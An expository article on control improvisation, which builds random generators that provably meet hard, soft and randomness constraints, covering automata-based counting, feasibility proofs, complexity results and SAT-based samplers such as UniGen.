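# Generating randomized behavior that provably satisfies hard constraints

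## Why random behavior needs a specification

Randomized synthesis is the automatic construction of programs that behave randomly while obeying fixed rules. The user specifies which behaviors the program may produce and how much they must vary. An algorithm then either builds a program that provably meets both requirements or reports that none exists. Randomized synthesis is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements in precise notation and proves that systems meet them. It also relies heavily on the theory of counting and sampling.

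A fuzz tester feeds random inputs to another program to see whether it fails. If that program is a network service, the inputs are sequences of packets, and most should follow the protocol because the service may discard malformed ones before the code worth testing runs. Fremont (2019) notes in *Algorithmic Improvisation* that there may be too many valid sequences to search exhaustively, and that randomness lets the tester cover them evenly. If the program is a media player, the inputs are audio files. Each file must follow the format, most should resemble a real recording, and they should differ from one another.

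A patrolling robot has another reason to vary its route, since anyone who can predict the route can plan around it. In a demonstration that Fremont describes, a drone must visit five locations, never the same one twice in a row, and make at most three visits before it recharges. It should visit each location exactly once on 80% of its routes.

The oldest case is a program that improvises a jazz solo over a given chord progression, presented in *Machine Improvisation with Formal Specifications* (Donzé, Valle and colleagues, 2014). A phrase has to start on certain beats. A note has to belong to the current chord or go well with it, unless it is a short passing note that leads immediately to a good note a semitone away. The solo should also differ from the reference melody, but not so much that a listener can no longer hear the connection.

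In all three cases, a deterministic program could obey the rules but would be useless. Fremont and Seshia (2018) warn in *Reactive Control Improvisation* that adding randomness to a finished program can easily break its correctness. The specification therefore has to include the requirement for variety along with the rules.

### Traces and constraints

A *trace* is a finite sequence of symbols that records one complete behavior, such as a route or a series of packets. Real traces are too long to work through by hand, so the examples below use a toy case from *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and colleagues, 2014), in which every trace has three symbols, each either 0 or 1.

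A *hard constraint* is a rule that every generated trace must satisfy with probability 1. In the toy case, the rule forbids two consecutive 1s. The strings 011, 110 and 111 break it, and the other five strings of length three make up the set I = {000, 001, 010, 100, 101}.

A *soft constraint* is weaker than a hard one. It requires a property to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the allowed failure rate, or it requires the average of some quantity, such as the length of a flight, to stay under a bound. In the toy example, the property is that a trace differs from 001 in at most one place. The traces in I with this property form the subset A = {000, 001, 101}, and with ε = 1/4 their total probability must be at least 3/4.

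A *randomness constraint* is a requirement on the distribution of traces. The usual one requires each trace in I to have a probability between a lower bound λ and an upper bound ρ. Setting ρ = 1/4 forces the generator to use at least four traces, since three traces at 1/4 each add up to 3/4. A positive λ keeps every valid trace possible, which suits a fuzz tester. A patrol can use λ = 0 and leave out many routes, as long as it doesn't favor any of the others too strongly.

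An *improviser* is a randomized algorithm whose output distribution meets the hard, soft and randomness constraints. For a robot, *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) uses the hard constraint for safety, the soft constraint for efficiency and the randomness constraint for unpredictability.

### Notation for rules and for chance

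An algorithm needs the rules in a form it can process, such as a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The automaton is *deterministic* if the current state and the symbol it reads determine exactly one next state. The toy rule needs three states: "clear", where the machine starts, "last symbol was 1", and "broken". From "clear", a 1 moves the machine to the second state and a 0 leaves it where it is. From the second state, a 0 moves it back to "clear" and another 1 moves it to "broken", which it never leaves. It accepts any trace that does not leave it in "broken", so it accepts 101 and rejects 110.

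*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about order and time, with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". The toy rule becomes "always, if the current symbol is 1, the next symbol is not 1", and a patrol rule might be "always avoid the hangar, and eventually reach the gate". Formulas can be far more compact than automata but are generally harder for algorithms to work with.

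Neither notation can represent chance in the surroundings, such as wind that pushes a drone off course. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which an agent picks actions and the next state is random. The action "fly north" might take the drone to the gate with probability 0.9 and to the fence with probability 0.1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For instance, a policy might make the drone fly north half the time and west half the time when it is at the dock. The policy and the model together determine the probability of every trace.

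*Entropy* measures the average unpredictability of a random outcome, in bits. It is the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

### Two obvious methods and their faults

The simplest way to obtain random valid traces is *rejection sampling*, which generates strings blindly and discards the invalid ones. If every string is equally likely to be generated, every valid string is equally likely in the output, as desired. But the share of strings that are valid shrinks quickly with length. In the toy case, five strings in eight are valid. At length 20, only 17,711 of 1,048,576 are, so finding a valid one takes about 59 attempts on average. At length 100, it takes about 1.4 billion. The expected number of attempts grows exponentially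 with length, by a factor of roughly 1.24 per symbol here, and this is a lenient rule. If only one packet in ten is legal at each step of a protocol, each additional packet multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten.

The other method builds the trace from left to right, choosing uniformly at each step among the symbols that the rule allows. Every trace it produces here is valid, so no attempt is wasted. But the traces are not equally likely, because a 1 forces the next symbol to be 0, and a forced step doesn't lower the trace's probability. The trace 000 needs three free choices, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The trace 010 needs only two, so its probability is 1/4.

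| Trace | In A? | Rejection sampling | Uniform choice among legal symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 001 | yes | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| 010 | no | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 100 | no | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 101 | yes | 1/5 | 1/4 |

The even distribution has an entropy of 2.32 bits and the skewed one has 2.25, a small difference. But entropy is an average, and the skew grows with length. At length 20, the symbol-by-symbol method produces the alternating trace 1010…10 with probability 1/1,024 and the trace of twenty 0s with probability 1/1,048,576. An opponent who always guesses the alternating trace is right about 17 times as often as against an even distribution. A tester using this method would rarely try the twenty 0s.

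Gaudel, Denise and colleagues (2008) describe the same fault in random testing. They note in *Coverage-biased Random Exploration of Models* that choosing the next state uniformly is far from optimal for coverage when a model branches irregularly. If one branch leads to a single trace and the other to a million, uniform choice still gives each branch half of the probability. Weighting each symbol by the number of valid traces it leaves open corrects this. In the toy case, three of the five valid traces begin with 0, so the first symbol should be 0 with probability 3/5.

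Choosing symbols one at a time has another weakness, which the toy rule doesn't show. A partial trace can break no rules so far and still have no valid completion. For example, a drone that must visit five locations in a fixed number of stops can move back and forth between the first two until too few stops remain for the others, and the planner detects the failure only at that point.

Even a perfectly uniform sampler may be the wrong choice. With ε = 1/4, the toy soft constraint requires A to have probability at least 3/4. Rejection sampling gives A probability 3/5 and the symbol-by-symbol method gives it 1/2, so both fail. A generator that picks 000, 001, 101 and 100 with probability 1/4 each satisfies the constraint and also meets the cap ρ = 1/4. A designer would be unlikely to choose this distribution without first specifying ε and ρ.

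### Randomness belongs to the distribution

Engineers often specify a system by a *trace property*, which is a set of acceptable traces. The system is correct if every trace it can produce lies in the set. Examples in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) include the rules that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file and that every request eventually gets a response.

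A trace property cannot require variety, because removing behaviors from a system never violates a trace property. If a generator that produces all five toy traces satisfies a trace property, then each of the five is acceptable, so a generator that always prints 000 satisfies the property too. The purpose of a randomness constraint is to prevent such removals.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. One of their examples is a bound on the mean response time over all executions. Whether one slow execution is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics developed since for such requirements, which arise in work on information flow, knowledge and robustness. The soft constraint is also a hyperproperty, as Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) explain, because it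 restricts the distribution and not any single trace. An improviser for the toy case may print 010, which lacks the soft property, as long as it doesn't do so too often.

A list of the possible traces is still not enough to specify random behavior, because the two samplers in the table can produce the same five traces and differ only in how often they produce each one. Some specification languages do include probabilities, and Fremont and Seshia grant that PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic, can express certain properties of a distribution. But they argue that no existing language can concisely state the simple requirement that no trace have a probability above ρ. Written naively, that requirement would take one clause per trace. Tools that construct controllers from temporal logic therefore give users no way to require variety. They may return a deterministic controller, which would fly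 a drone along the same route whenever its surroundings behave the same way.

### From jazz to a formal problem

The formal problem arose in computer music and drew on work in string matching. *Factor oracle* (Allauzen, Crochemore and Raffinot, 1999) introduced an automaton, called the *factor oracle*, for indexing a text with little memory. It is built from a single word and has m + 1 states for a word of m letters. It accepts every substring of the word and some other strings. The oracle for abbbaab, for instance, accepts aba, which is not a substring.

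Assayag and Dubnov (2004), in *Using Factor Oracles for Machine Improvisation*, saw that such an automaton could learn a melody while a musician was still playing it. To improvise, their program walks through the oracle. At each step it either plays the next note of the original, with a set probability, or jumps back to an earlier point that shares the most recent notes and continues from there. With the melody b b a c, it can play b b, jump back to the point after the first b, and continue with b a c, which gives b b b a c. With a probability close to 1, the program reproduces long stretches of the original, and lowering the probability makes it depart from the original more often.

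This walk doesn't enforce any rules. Even if c must follow every a, the program can play b b a, jump back to the start and play b. Researchers at Berkeley supplied the missing guarantee. According to Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and the music researcher David Wessel conceived the general problem in 2013, and a technical report appeared that November. Donzé and colleagues then wrote the rules of rhythm and harmony as finite automata and ran them in step with the factor oracle, adding a permitted note wherever the combination got stuck. They also generated solos on a blues melody with and without the rules, following the original with probability 0.8 at each step. The solo without rules contained several notes that fit neither the chord nor the surrounding notes. This example comes from a single tune, but one would expect such notes when no rules are enforced.

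Their definition already had all three kinds of constraint, and the soft one was closeness to the original melody. The method did not guarantee that closeness. They adjusted the probability of following the original and found by experiment how far the solos strayed.

Fremont and colleagues removed the musical elements from the definition of *control improvisation*, the problem of deciding whether an improviser exists for given constraints and constructing one if it does. They also gave the first algorithms with guarantees for this problem. They set an upper bound ρ on the probability of each trace but no lower bound, because they thought it too restrictive to require that every valid trace be possible. Their 2017 version includes an optional lower bound λ, which a fuzz tester needs if it must be able to generate every valid input.

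## Control improvisation: exact synthesis from finite automata

A control improvisation problem has seven parts: H, S, m, n, ε, λ and ρ. H and S are *specifications*, which are finite descriptions of sets of traces. The simplest kind is a finite automaton. The hard specification H accepts the traces that obey the hard constraint, and the soft specification S accepts those that have the soft property. The whole numbers m and n are the minimum and maximum trace lengths. The set I contains every trace of length m to n that H accepts, and A contains the traces in I that S also accepts.

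Fremont and colleagues call a probability distribution D over traces an *improvising distribution* if it meets three conditions:

- Hard constraint: a trace drawn from D lies in I with probability 1.
- Soft constraint: a trace drawn from D lies in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness constraint: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every trace w in I.

The problem is *feasible* if such a distribution exists. An algorithm that solves it must decide whether it is feasible and, if so, output an improviser. The improviser generates the whole trace by itself. Fremont and Seshia later required the same three conditions to hold against every opponent who acts between the improviser's moves. The soft constraint here always bounds a probability. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* later added bounds on average cost.

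The 2014 version of the problem had no length bounds. Fremont notes that this made the problem undecidable for probabilistic automata, whose moves are random, meaning that no algorithm could determine feasibility in every case. The length bounds make I finite, so the problem becomes decidable.

An improviser must finish in finite time on average, but a single run has no fixed time limit. This is because computers typically make random choices with fair coin flips, and k flips can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. So a program with a fixed limit on its flips cannot produce an outcome with probability exactly 1/3, as Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues (2019) point out in *#NFA admits an FPRAS*. A program without a limit can flip two coins, assign three of the four results to three outcomes, and start again on the fourth. This takes 8/3 flips on average, though an unlucky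 run may take many more.

### When an improviser exists

Feasibility depends on the specifications only through two numbers, the sizes of I and A. Fremont and colleagues prove that an improviser exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ
2. (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|
3. |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

If λ = 0, both 1/λ and ε/λ count as infinite, so the inequalities that involve λ hold automatically.

Each condition is necessary. If no trace may have probability above ρ, the total probability of the traces in I is at most ρ|I|. This total must be 1, so |I| is at least 1/ρ. If every trace in I must have probability at least λ, the total is at least λ|I|, so |I| is at most 1/λ. The traces in A must have total probability at least 1 − ε, and each can have at most ρ, which gives condition 2. The traces in I but outside A must each have probability at least λ, and the soft constraint limits their total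 to at most ε, which gives condition 3.

To prove that the conditions are also sufficient, one constructs a distribution. Give every trace in I but outside A the minimum, λ, and divide the remaining probability evenly over A. If this would put the traces in A above ρ, give each of them exactly ρ and divide the leftover evenly over the rest of I. (If A is empty, condition 2 forces ε = 1, and the even distribution over I works.)

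Suppose first that the cap isn't needed. The traces outside A have total probability λ(|I| − |A|), which is at most ε by condition 3, so the soft constraint holds. The traces in A share the remaining 1 − λ(|I| − |A|). Since λ|I| ≤ 1 by condition 1, this is at least λ|A|, so each trace in A has probability at least λ.

Now suppose the cap is needed. The traces in A have total probability ρ|A|, which is at least 1 − ε by condition 2. The remaining probability, 1 − ρ|A|, is more than the traces in I outside A had at first, so each of those traces still has probability at least λ. Since ρ|I| ≥ 1 by condition 1, the remaining probability is at most ρ(|I| − |A|), so none of those traces has probability above ρ. All three constraints hold in both cases, which completes the proof.

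The construction also achieves the lowest possible failure rate. This rate, q, is the total probability outside A, and it equals the larger of 1 − ρ|A| and λ(|I| − |A|). It can't be lower because the total probability of A is at most ρ|A| and that of the rest of I is at least λ(|I| − |A|). A designer who knows |I| and |A| can therefore calculate how much a given amount of randomness reduces reliability before building anything.

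In the toy case, no two 1s may be adjacent and the soft property is to differ from 001 in at most one place, so |I| = 5 and |A| = 3. With ε = 0 and ρ = 1/4, condition 2 requires four traces in A, but there are only three. Raising ρ to 1/3 or ε to 1/4 fixes this.

| ε | λ | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | infeasible: A needs 4 traces and has 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 000, 001 and 101 at 1/3 each |
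| 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 000, 001 and 101 at 1/4 each; 010 and 100 at 1/8 each |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/4 | infeasible: 010 and 100 need 2/5 between them and may have only 1/4 |
| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | all five at 1/5 |
| any | 0 | 1/6 | infeasible: I needs 6 traces and has 5 |

No improviser exists when ρ is below 1/5. With λ = 0 and ρ between 1/5 and 1/3, the lowest failure rate is 1 − 3ρ. Every trace can therefore have the soft property when the cap ρ is 1/3, but at least a quarter of the traces must lack it when the cap is 1/4, and at least two fifths when the cap is 1/5.

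The distribution in the third row has three probabilities of 1/4 and two of 1/8. The sampler that chooses uniformly among legal symbols produces the same five values, so the two distributions have the same entropy. But that sampler assigns the values to different traces and gives A a probability of only 1/2, while the improviser gives it 3/4.

### What each bound is for

The lower bound λ is used to ensure coverage. Suppose a program crashes on exactly one valid input, and a fuzz tester generates each valid input with probability at least 1/8. The chance that 20 independent tests all miss the crash is then at most (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. With λ = 0 there is no such bound. The generator that picks each of 000, 001, 101 and 100 with probability 1/4 satisfies the constraints in the third row of the table, but it never produces 010, so it would miss a crash on that input.

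The upper bound ρ limits predictability, since an opponent who guesses one complete trace is right with probability at most ρ. Fremont and colleagues say music needs only this bound, because it doesn't matter whether every possible melody can occur as long as none occurs too often.

Setting either bound to 1/|I| forces uniform sampling. If each of the five toy traces must have probability at least 1/5, each must have exactly 1/5, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. An upper bound of 1/5 has the same effect, because otherwise the total would be less than 1. Uniform sampling is therefore a special case of control improvisation, and it satisfies the soft constraint only if A makes up at least a fraction 1 − ε of I.

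Both bounds count traces as different even if they differ only in ways that don't matter to the user, so a thousand patrol routes that differ only in their last turn count as a thousand different traces. Fremont and colleagues considered requiring a minimum distance between traces but decided against it, because not every application has a natural measure of distance. A related problem is that a log can list independent events in either order, so several strings may describe the same behavior. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) observes that the number of equivalent strings varies widely between behaviors, so sampling uniformly over strings favors the behaviors that can be written in many ways.

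### Combining the automata

The construction in the proof needs the sizes of I and A and a way to sample from each part of I. Listing all the traces would work for the toy case but not for realistic lengths. With automata, we can compute the sizes and sample without listing the traces.

The *product* of two deterministic automata runs both on the same trace and accepts it if both do. It has one state for each pair of their states. In the toy case, H tracks whether the last symbol was 1, and S tracks the position in the trace and the number of differences from 001 so far. Their product accepts A. Swapping S's accepting and rejecting states makes the product accept the rest of I instead. A third automaton that counts symbols up to n can enforce the length bounds.

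The same method works for the patrol drone that must visit five locations. One automaton tracks which locations the drone has visited (32 possibilities), another tracks the most recent one (six possibilities, including none), and a third counts visits since the last recharge (zero to three). Their product needs at most 32 × 6 × 4 = 768 states, plus one for routes that have already broken a rule.

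The sizes multiply, however, so ten rules with ten states each could require ten billion states. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (Denise, Gaudel and colleagues, 2006) addresses the same growth in systems of many modules running at once. If the modules don't interact, one can avoid building the product by drawing at random how many steps each module contributes, sampling a trace from each, and interleaving the traces. The result is almost uniform for long traces, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the largest module. This method doesn't work for the drone's rules, because they all constrain the same sequence of visits.

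Some soft properties fit into an automaton only as approximations. One is a solo's closeness to the original melody, which the early jazz improviser couldn't guarantee. Fremont and colleagues measure it by how often the solo jumps within the factor oracle. A finite automaton can't count jumps without limit, but it can track which of the last k steps were jumps and require their number to stay within a range. This takes up to 2ᵏ copies of the oracle. For a melody of four notes, whose oracle has five states, a window of three steps can require up to 40 states, and a window of twenty can require more than five million.

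### Counting completions and walking through them

The next step is to count, for each state, how many ways there are to complete a trace from there. Write c(s, k) for the number of accepted completions of length k from state s. If k = 0, the count is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. For larger k, it is the sum of c(t, k − 1) over the states t to which each possible symbol leads. This is *dynamic programming*: each row of the table uses only the row above it, so no work is repeated. For the toy hard constraint, the table is:

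| Symbols left | "clear" | "last symbol was 1" | "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For example, a trace in "clear" with two symbols left can continue with a 0, which leaves two completions, or a 1, which leaves one, so the entry is 3. The count for the starting state with three symbols left is 5, the size of I.

To sample uniformly, the improviser chooses each symbol with probability proportional to the number of completions it leaves. At the start, a 0 leaves three and a 1 leaves two, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 3/5. After a 0, the second symbol is 0 with probability 2/3, and after 00 the third is 0 with probability 1/2. The trace 000 therefore has probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. The trace 010 has probability 3/5 × 1/3 × 1, which is also 1/5.

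This works in general because the fractions cancel when the step probabilities are multiplied. Each step's probability is the count after the step divided by the count before it, so each numerator is the next step's denominator. Only the last numerator, 1, and the first denominator, |I|, remain, so every trace has probability 1/|I|. If traces can have different lengths, the improviser first picks a length with probability proportional to the number of valid traces of that length, then generates a trace of that length in the same way.

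The walk also avoids dead ends, such as states where a drone has too few stops left to visit its remaining locations. These states have zero completions, so the walk never enters one and never has to backtrack.

The method goes back to work by Timothy Hickey and Jacques Cohen in 1983. The table has one row for each number of remaining symbols and one column for each state, and it can be reused for any number of samples. Denise and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic operations needed to fill the table and to draw a trace both grow linearly with the trace length. For traces of length 100 in the toy example, the table has 303 entries, while I contains about 9.3 × 10²⁰ traces. The walk takes 100 steps per trace, whereas rejection sampling needs more than a billion attempts.

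### Weighting A and the rest of I

Uniform sampling ignores the soft constraint, so the improviser keeps two tables, one for the product automaton that accepts A and one for the product automaton that accepts the rest of I. For each sample, it walks through the first automaton with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q.

With ε = ρ = 1/4 and λ = 0, q is 1/4. In three runs out of four, the improviser samples from {000, 001, 101}. Two of these begin with 0, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 2/3, and each trace has an overall probability of 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. In the remaining runs, it samples from {010, 100}, and each trace has an overall probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Over all runs, the first symbol is 0 with probability 5/8, slightly more than the 3/5 it would be under uniform sampling.

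Many other distributions may meet the same constraints, but whenever a problem is feasible, a biased coin and two uniform samplers are enough to build an improviser. The procedure therefore works for any notation in which an algorithm can compute the overlap and difference of two specifications, count the traces in a specification, and sample them uniformly. If those operations are fast, constructing an improviser is also fast.

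### Which specifications are easy

"Fast" here means in *polynomial time*, with a running time that grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Fremont and colleagues require this of both the algorithm that constructs the improviser and the improviser itself. If only the construction algorithm had to be fast, it could leave an exponentially long search to the improviser.

The procedure meets this standard if H and S are both deterministic automata, but it fails with nondeterministic ones. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Suppose such an automaton accepts every trace containing a 1, with one accepting path for each 1 in the trace. Then 001 has one accepting path and 111 has three. The table counts paths, so it gives 12 for length three, although only seven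 traces of that length contain a 1. The walk would produce 111 with probability 1/4 and 001 with probability 1/12. In a deterministic automaton, each accepted trace has exactly one path, so counting paths also counts traces.

Every nondeterministic automaton has an equivalent deterministic one, but it may be exponentially larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton can check the rule "the tenth symbol from the end is 1" with 11 states, while a deterministic one needs 1,024.

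A more efficient exact method is also unlikely. Fremont and colleagues prove that control improvisation is *#P-hard* if either specification is a nondeterministic automaton. It is then at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which most researchers believe no efficient exact algorithm exists. Their proof lets S accept everything and sets ε = λ = 0 and ρ = 1/N. By the feasibility theorem, the problem is then feasible exactly when I contains at least N traces, so anyone who can decide feasibility can find |I| by trying different values of N. For the toy rule, N = 5 is feasible and N = 6 is not, so |I| = 5. Binary search requires testing few values of N even for astronomically large sets, so deciding feasibility must be about as hard as counting. Exact counting for nondeterministic automata is #P-complete, as Meel and de Colnet (2025) note in *Towards practical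 FPRAS for #NFA*.

File formats often need more than a finite automaton, which can't track arbitrarily deep nesting. A *context-free grammar* can describe such nesting with rules for replacing symbols by strings. For example, three rules that replace P with PP, (P) or () generate all correctly nested parentheses. This grammar is *ambiguous* because ()()() has two derivations, in which the first P of PP produces either one pair or two. In an *unambiguous* grammar, each string has exactly one derivation, so the number of derivations equals the number of strings. Designers of practical formats often choose unambiguous grammars anyway because they make parsing faster.

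Control improvisation takes polynomial time if one specification is an unambiguous grammar and the other is a deterministic automaton. For example, a fuzz tester for an audio player could use the grammar of the file format as H and an automaton that measures similarity to a real recording as S. Combining the two takes time proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the number of states in the automaton, which Fremont considers practical for relatively small automata.

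The reverse case, with the grammar as S, is harder because the traces outside A may not have a context-free grammar. But sampling requires only the number of completions outside A for any prefix of a trace, which is the number in I minus the number in A. Both are easy to compute, and the walk then proceeds as before.

Control improvisation is #P-hard when both specifications are unambiguous grammars. The proof uses a puzzle whose tiles each have one string on top and another on the bottom. A solution is a sequence of tiles, no longer than a given limit, whose top and bottom strings spell the same text. For example, if tile 1 has a over ab and tile 2 has bc over c, the sequence 1, 2 spells abc on both sides. One grammar generates the top text of every tile sequence, followed by the tile names in reverse order, and the other does the same for the bottom text. Both grammars are unambiguous because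 the names determine the sequence. Each string generated by both grammars corresponds to exactly one solution, so finding |A| means counting solutions, and such puzzles can encode any counting problem in #P.

| Hard specification | Soft: deterministic automaton | Soft: unambiguous grammar | Soft: nondeterministic automaton or ambiguous grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-hard |
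| Unambiguous grammar | polynomial time | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Nondeterministic automaton or ambiguous grammar | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

For any notation in which checking a single trace takes polynomial time, the problem can be solved in polynomial time given a subroutine for #P problems. These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Approximate counting takes polynomial time for nondeterministic automata and, according to *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (2024), for all context-free grammars. Solvers for logical formulas can also sample approximately from specifications too large to write out as automata.

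### Several soft constraints

Hard constraints can always be combined into one by taking the product of their automata, though the result may be very large. Soft constraints don't combine in this way. Suppose that the toy generator, with ρ = 1/4, must produce a trace close to 001 with probability at least 3/4 and a trace ending in 0 with probability at least 3/4. Each constraint is feasible alone, since three traces are close to 001 and three end in 0. To satisfy both, the generator must produce traces with both properties with probability at least 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. Only 000 has both properties, and its probability can be at most 1/4. If both thresholds drop to 5/8, the generator can satisfy them by giving 000 probability 1/4 and the other four traces 3/16 each.

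Feasibility thus depends on how the soft properties overlap, and Fremont and colleagues found no simple set of inequalities that covers every case. They instead group the traces in I by which soft properties they have. Traces in the same group can share their probability equally, so only the total for each group is unknown. Every constraint is then a linear inequality in these totals, and a standard linear programming algorithm either finds suitable totals or shows that none exist.

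With j soft constraints there are up to 2ʲ groups. Fremont shows that the method runs in polynomial time for any fixed j if the basic operations do, but the running time rises steeply as j grows. If j can be arbitrary, the problem is #P-hard even for deterministic automata, and the best general algorithm he gives takes exponential time.

The extension came from a practical problem in *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues, 2015). The task was to switch the lights in an empty house on and off as if someone were at home, while limiting power consumption at different times of day. The natural formulation has 24 soft constraints, one for each hour, and so almost 17 million groups. Fremont thought a linear program of that size might be manageable, but building an automaton for every group was not. The paper therefore used a heuristic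 method that learned a random model from recorded household behavior and adjusted it until it met the hourly limits.

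## Sampling when the valid behaviors are too many to count

The counting table for an automaton has a column for every state, and combining rules multiplies the number of states. Logical formulas avoid this growth. A *Boolean formula* connects variables, each true (1) or false (0), with words such as "and", "or" and "not". A *solution* is a choice of values that makes the formula true. With one variable per symbol, the toy rule against adjacent 1s becomes "not both x₁ and x₂, and not both x₂ and x₃", and its five solutions are the five traces in I. To combine ten rules, we join their formulas with "and". Fremont and colleagues point out that the resulting formula grows only linearly.

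The drawback is that even finding one solution may be hard. A *SAT solver* is a program that either finds a solution or proves that there is none. It may take exponential time in the worst case, though solvers now handle many practical formulas with millions of variables. Approximate counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, because an estimate within a fixed factor of the true count distinguishes zero solutions from one or more. Practical counters and samplers for formulas therefore use a solver for the search and are designed to call it as rarely as possible.

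A solver alone samples poorly because it stops at the first solution it finds. Randomizing its search can still produce a highly skewed distribution, according to *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2014). The paper's sampler, UniGen, has the solver list all the solutions in a small random part of the solution set, then picks one.

### Random cells

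UniGen selects this part with *parity constraints*, each of which requires an even number, or an odd number, of certain variables to equal 1. The sampler flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, and one more coin to choose between even and odd. In the toy case, suppose the coins select x₁ and x₃. The traces 000, 010 and 101 have an even number of 1s in these positions, while 001 and 100 have an odd number. This divides the five traces into two *cells*, and the last coin picks one. The sampler lists the traces in that cell and chooses one uniformly at random.

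For this choice of variables, each trace in the larger cell has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and each trace in the smaller cell has probability 1/4. Other choices of variables produce other cells, so the differences largely cancel out. If the sampler starts over whenever it picks an empty cell, 010 has an overall probability of 21.3% and each of the other four traces has 19.7%.

With k parity constraints there are 2ᵏ cells, and every solution has the same chance, 1/2ᵏ, of falling in the selected one. Any two solutions fall there independently of each other, which keeps most cells close to the average size. If the selected cell holds 64 solutions on average, the standard deviation of its size is at most 8.

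### Approximate counting

To choose k, the sampler needs a rough estimate of the number of solutions, which it gets from an *approximate counter*. The counter adds parity constraints until the solver can list every solution in the selected cell, then multiplies the number of solutions in that cell by the number of cells. Suppose a formula has 2²⁰ solutions, or about a million, and the counter stops at 14 constraints. This gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells with an average of 64 solutions each. If the selected cell holds 60, the estimate is 60 × 16,384 = 983,040, about 6% too low.

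An unlucky set of constraints can give a much worse estimate, so the counter repeats the procedure and takes the median. If each estimate has a 1/4 probability of falling outside the permitted range, the median of nine can fall outside it only if at least five of the estimates do, which has a probability of about 5%. More repetitions reduce the risk further.

ApproxMC, first proposed in 2013, works this way, and *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art. The user chooses a *tolerance* τ and a confidence level, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + τ of the true count with at least that confidence. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) applies the same procedure to formulas that can also contain arithmetic.

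### UniGen and its guarantee

UniGen works in four steps:

1. Ask the solver for solutions, up to a limit. If it finds them all before reaching the limit, pick one uniformly.
2. Otherwise, estimate the number of solutions to within a factor of 1.8 and use the estimate to compute a short range of values for k.
3. For each k in the range, draw k parity constraints and list the solutions in the selected cell. Stop when a cell has an acceptable size.
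4. Pick a solution uniformly from that cell, or report failure if no cell was acceptable.

The first two steps run only once per formula, however many samples the user wants.

A sampler is *almost uniform* with tolerance τ if it returns each of the |I| solutions with a probability between 1/((1 + τ)|I|) and (1 + τ)/|I|. These bounds are of the same kind as λ and ρ in control improvisation. UniGen's proof requires τ to be above 1.71 and guarantees that at least 62% of runs succeed. Chakraborty and colleagues set τ to 6 in their experiments, for which an acceptable cell holds 26 to 62 solutions. At that setting, some solutions may appear seven times as often as under uniform sampling, and others only one seventh as often. If 1% of valid inputs trigger a fault, each test is therefore guaranteed only a 0.14% chance of triggering it, and a tester may need seven times as many tests as uniform sampling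 would.

The measured distribution was much better than this. Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions and did the same with an exactly uniform sampler. The two sets of frequencies were almost indistinguishable. This comparison is practical only for small solution sets, but other researchers have developed statistical checks that need fewer samples.

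Much of UniGen's speed comes from shorter parity constraints. A constraint over all the variables includes half of them on average, and long constraints slow the solver down. In many formulas, a few variables determine the rest, just as a circuit's inputs determine its internal signals, so UniGen draws its constraints over only those few. In the largest formula tested, 31 of the 486,193 variables determined all the others, so a constraint contained about 16 variables instead of about 243,000. UniGen took 13 minutes per sample on this formula, while its predecessor, UniWit, produced no samples in 20 hours.

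Delannoy and Meel (2022), in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, removed the lower limit on the tolerance. Choosing uniformly within a cell favors solutions in small cells. Their sampler, UniSamp, instead draws a random number between 1 and the largest cell size it accepts, and returns the solution at that position in the list of the cell's solutions. If the list is too short, the run fails. With one parity constraint and a maximum size of five, every toy trace would have probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, which is exactly uniform, but half of the runs would fail. In larger problems, some unevenness remains because the sampler discards cells above the maximum size.

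| Sampler | Tolerance the proof allows | Tolerance in tests | Guaranteed success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen | above 1.71 | 6 | 62% | 98–100% |
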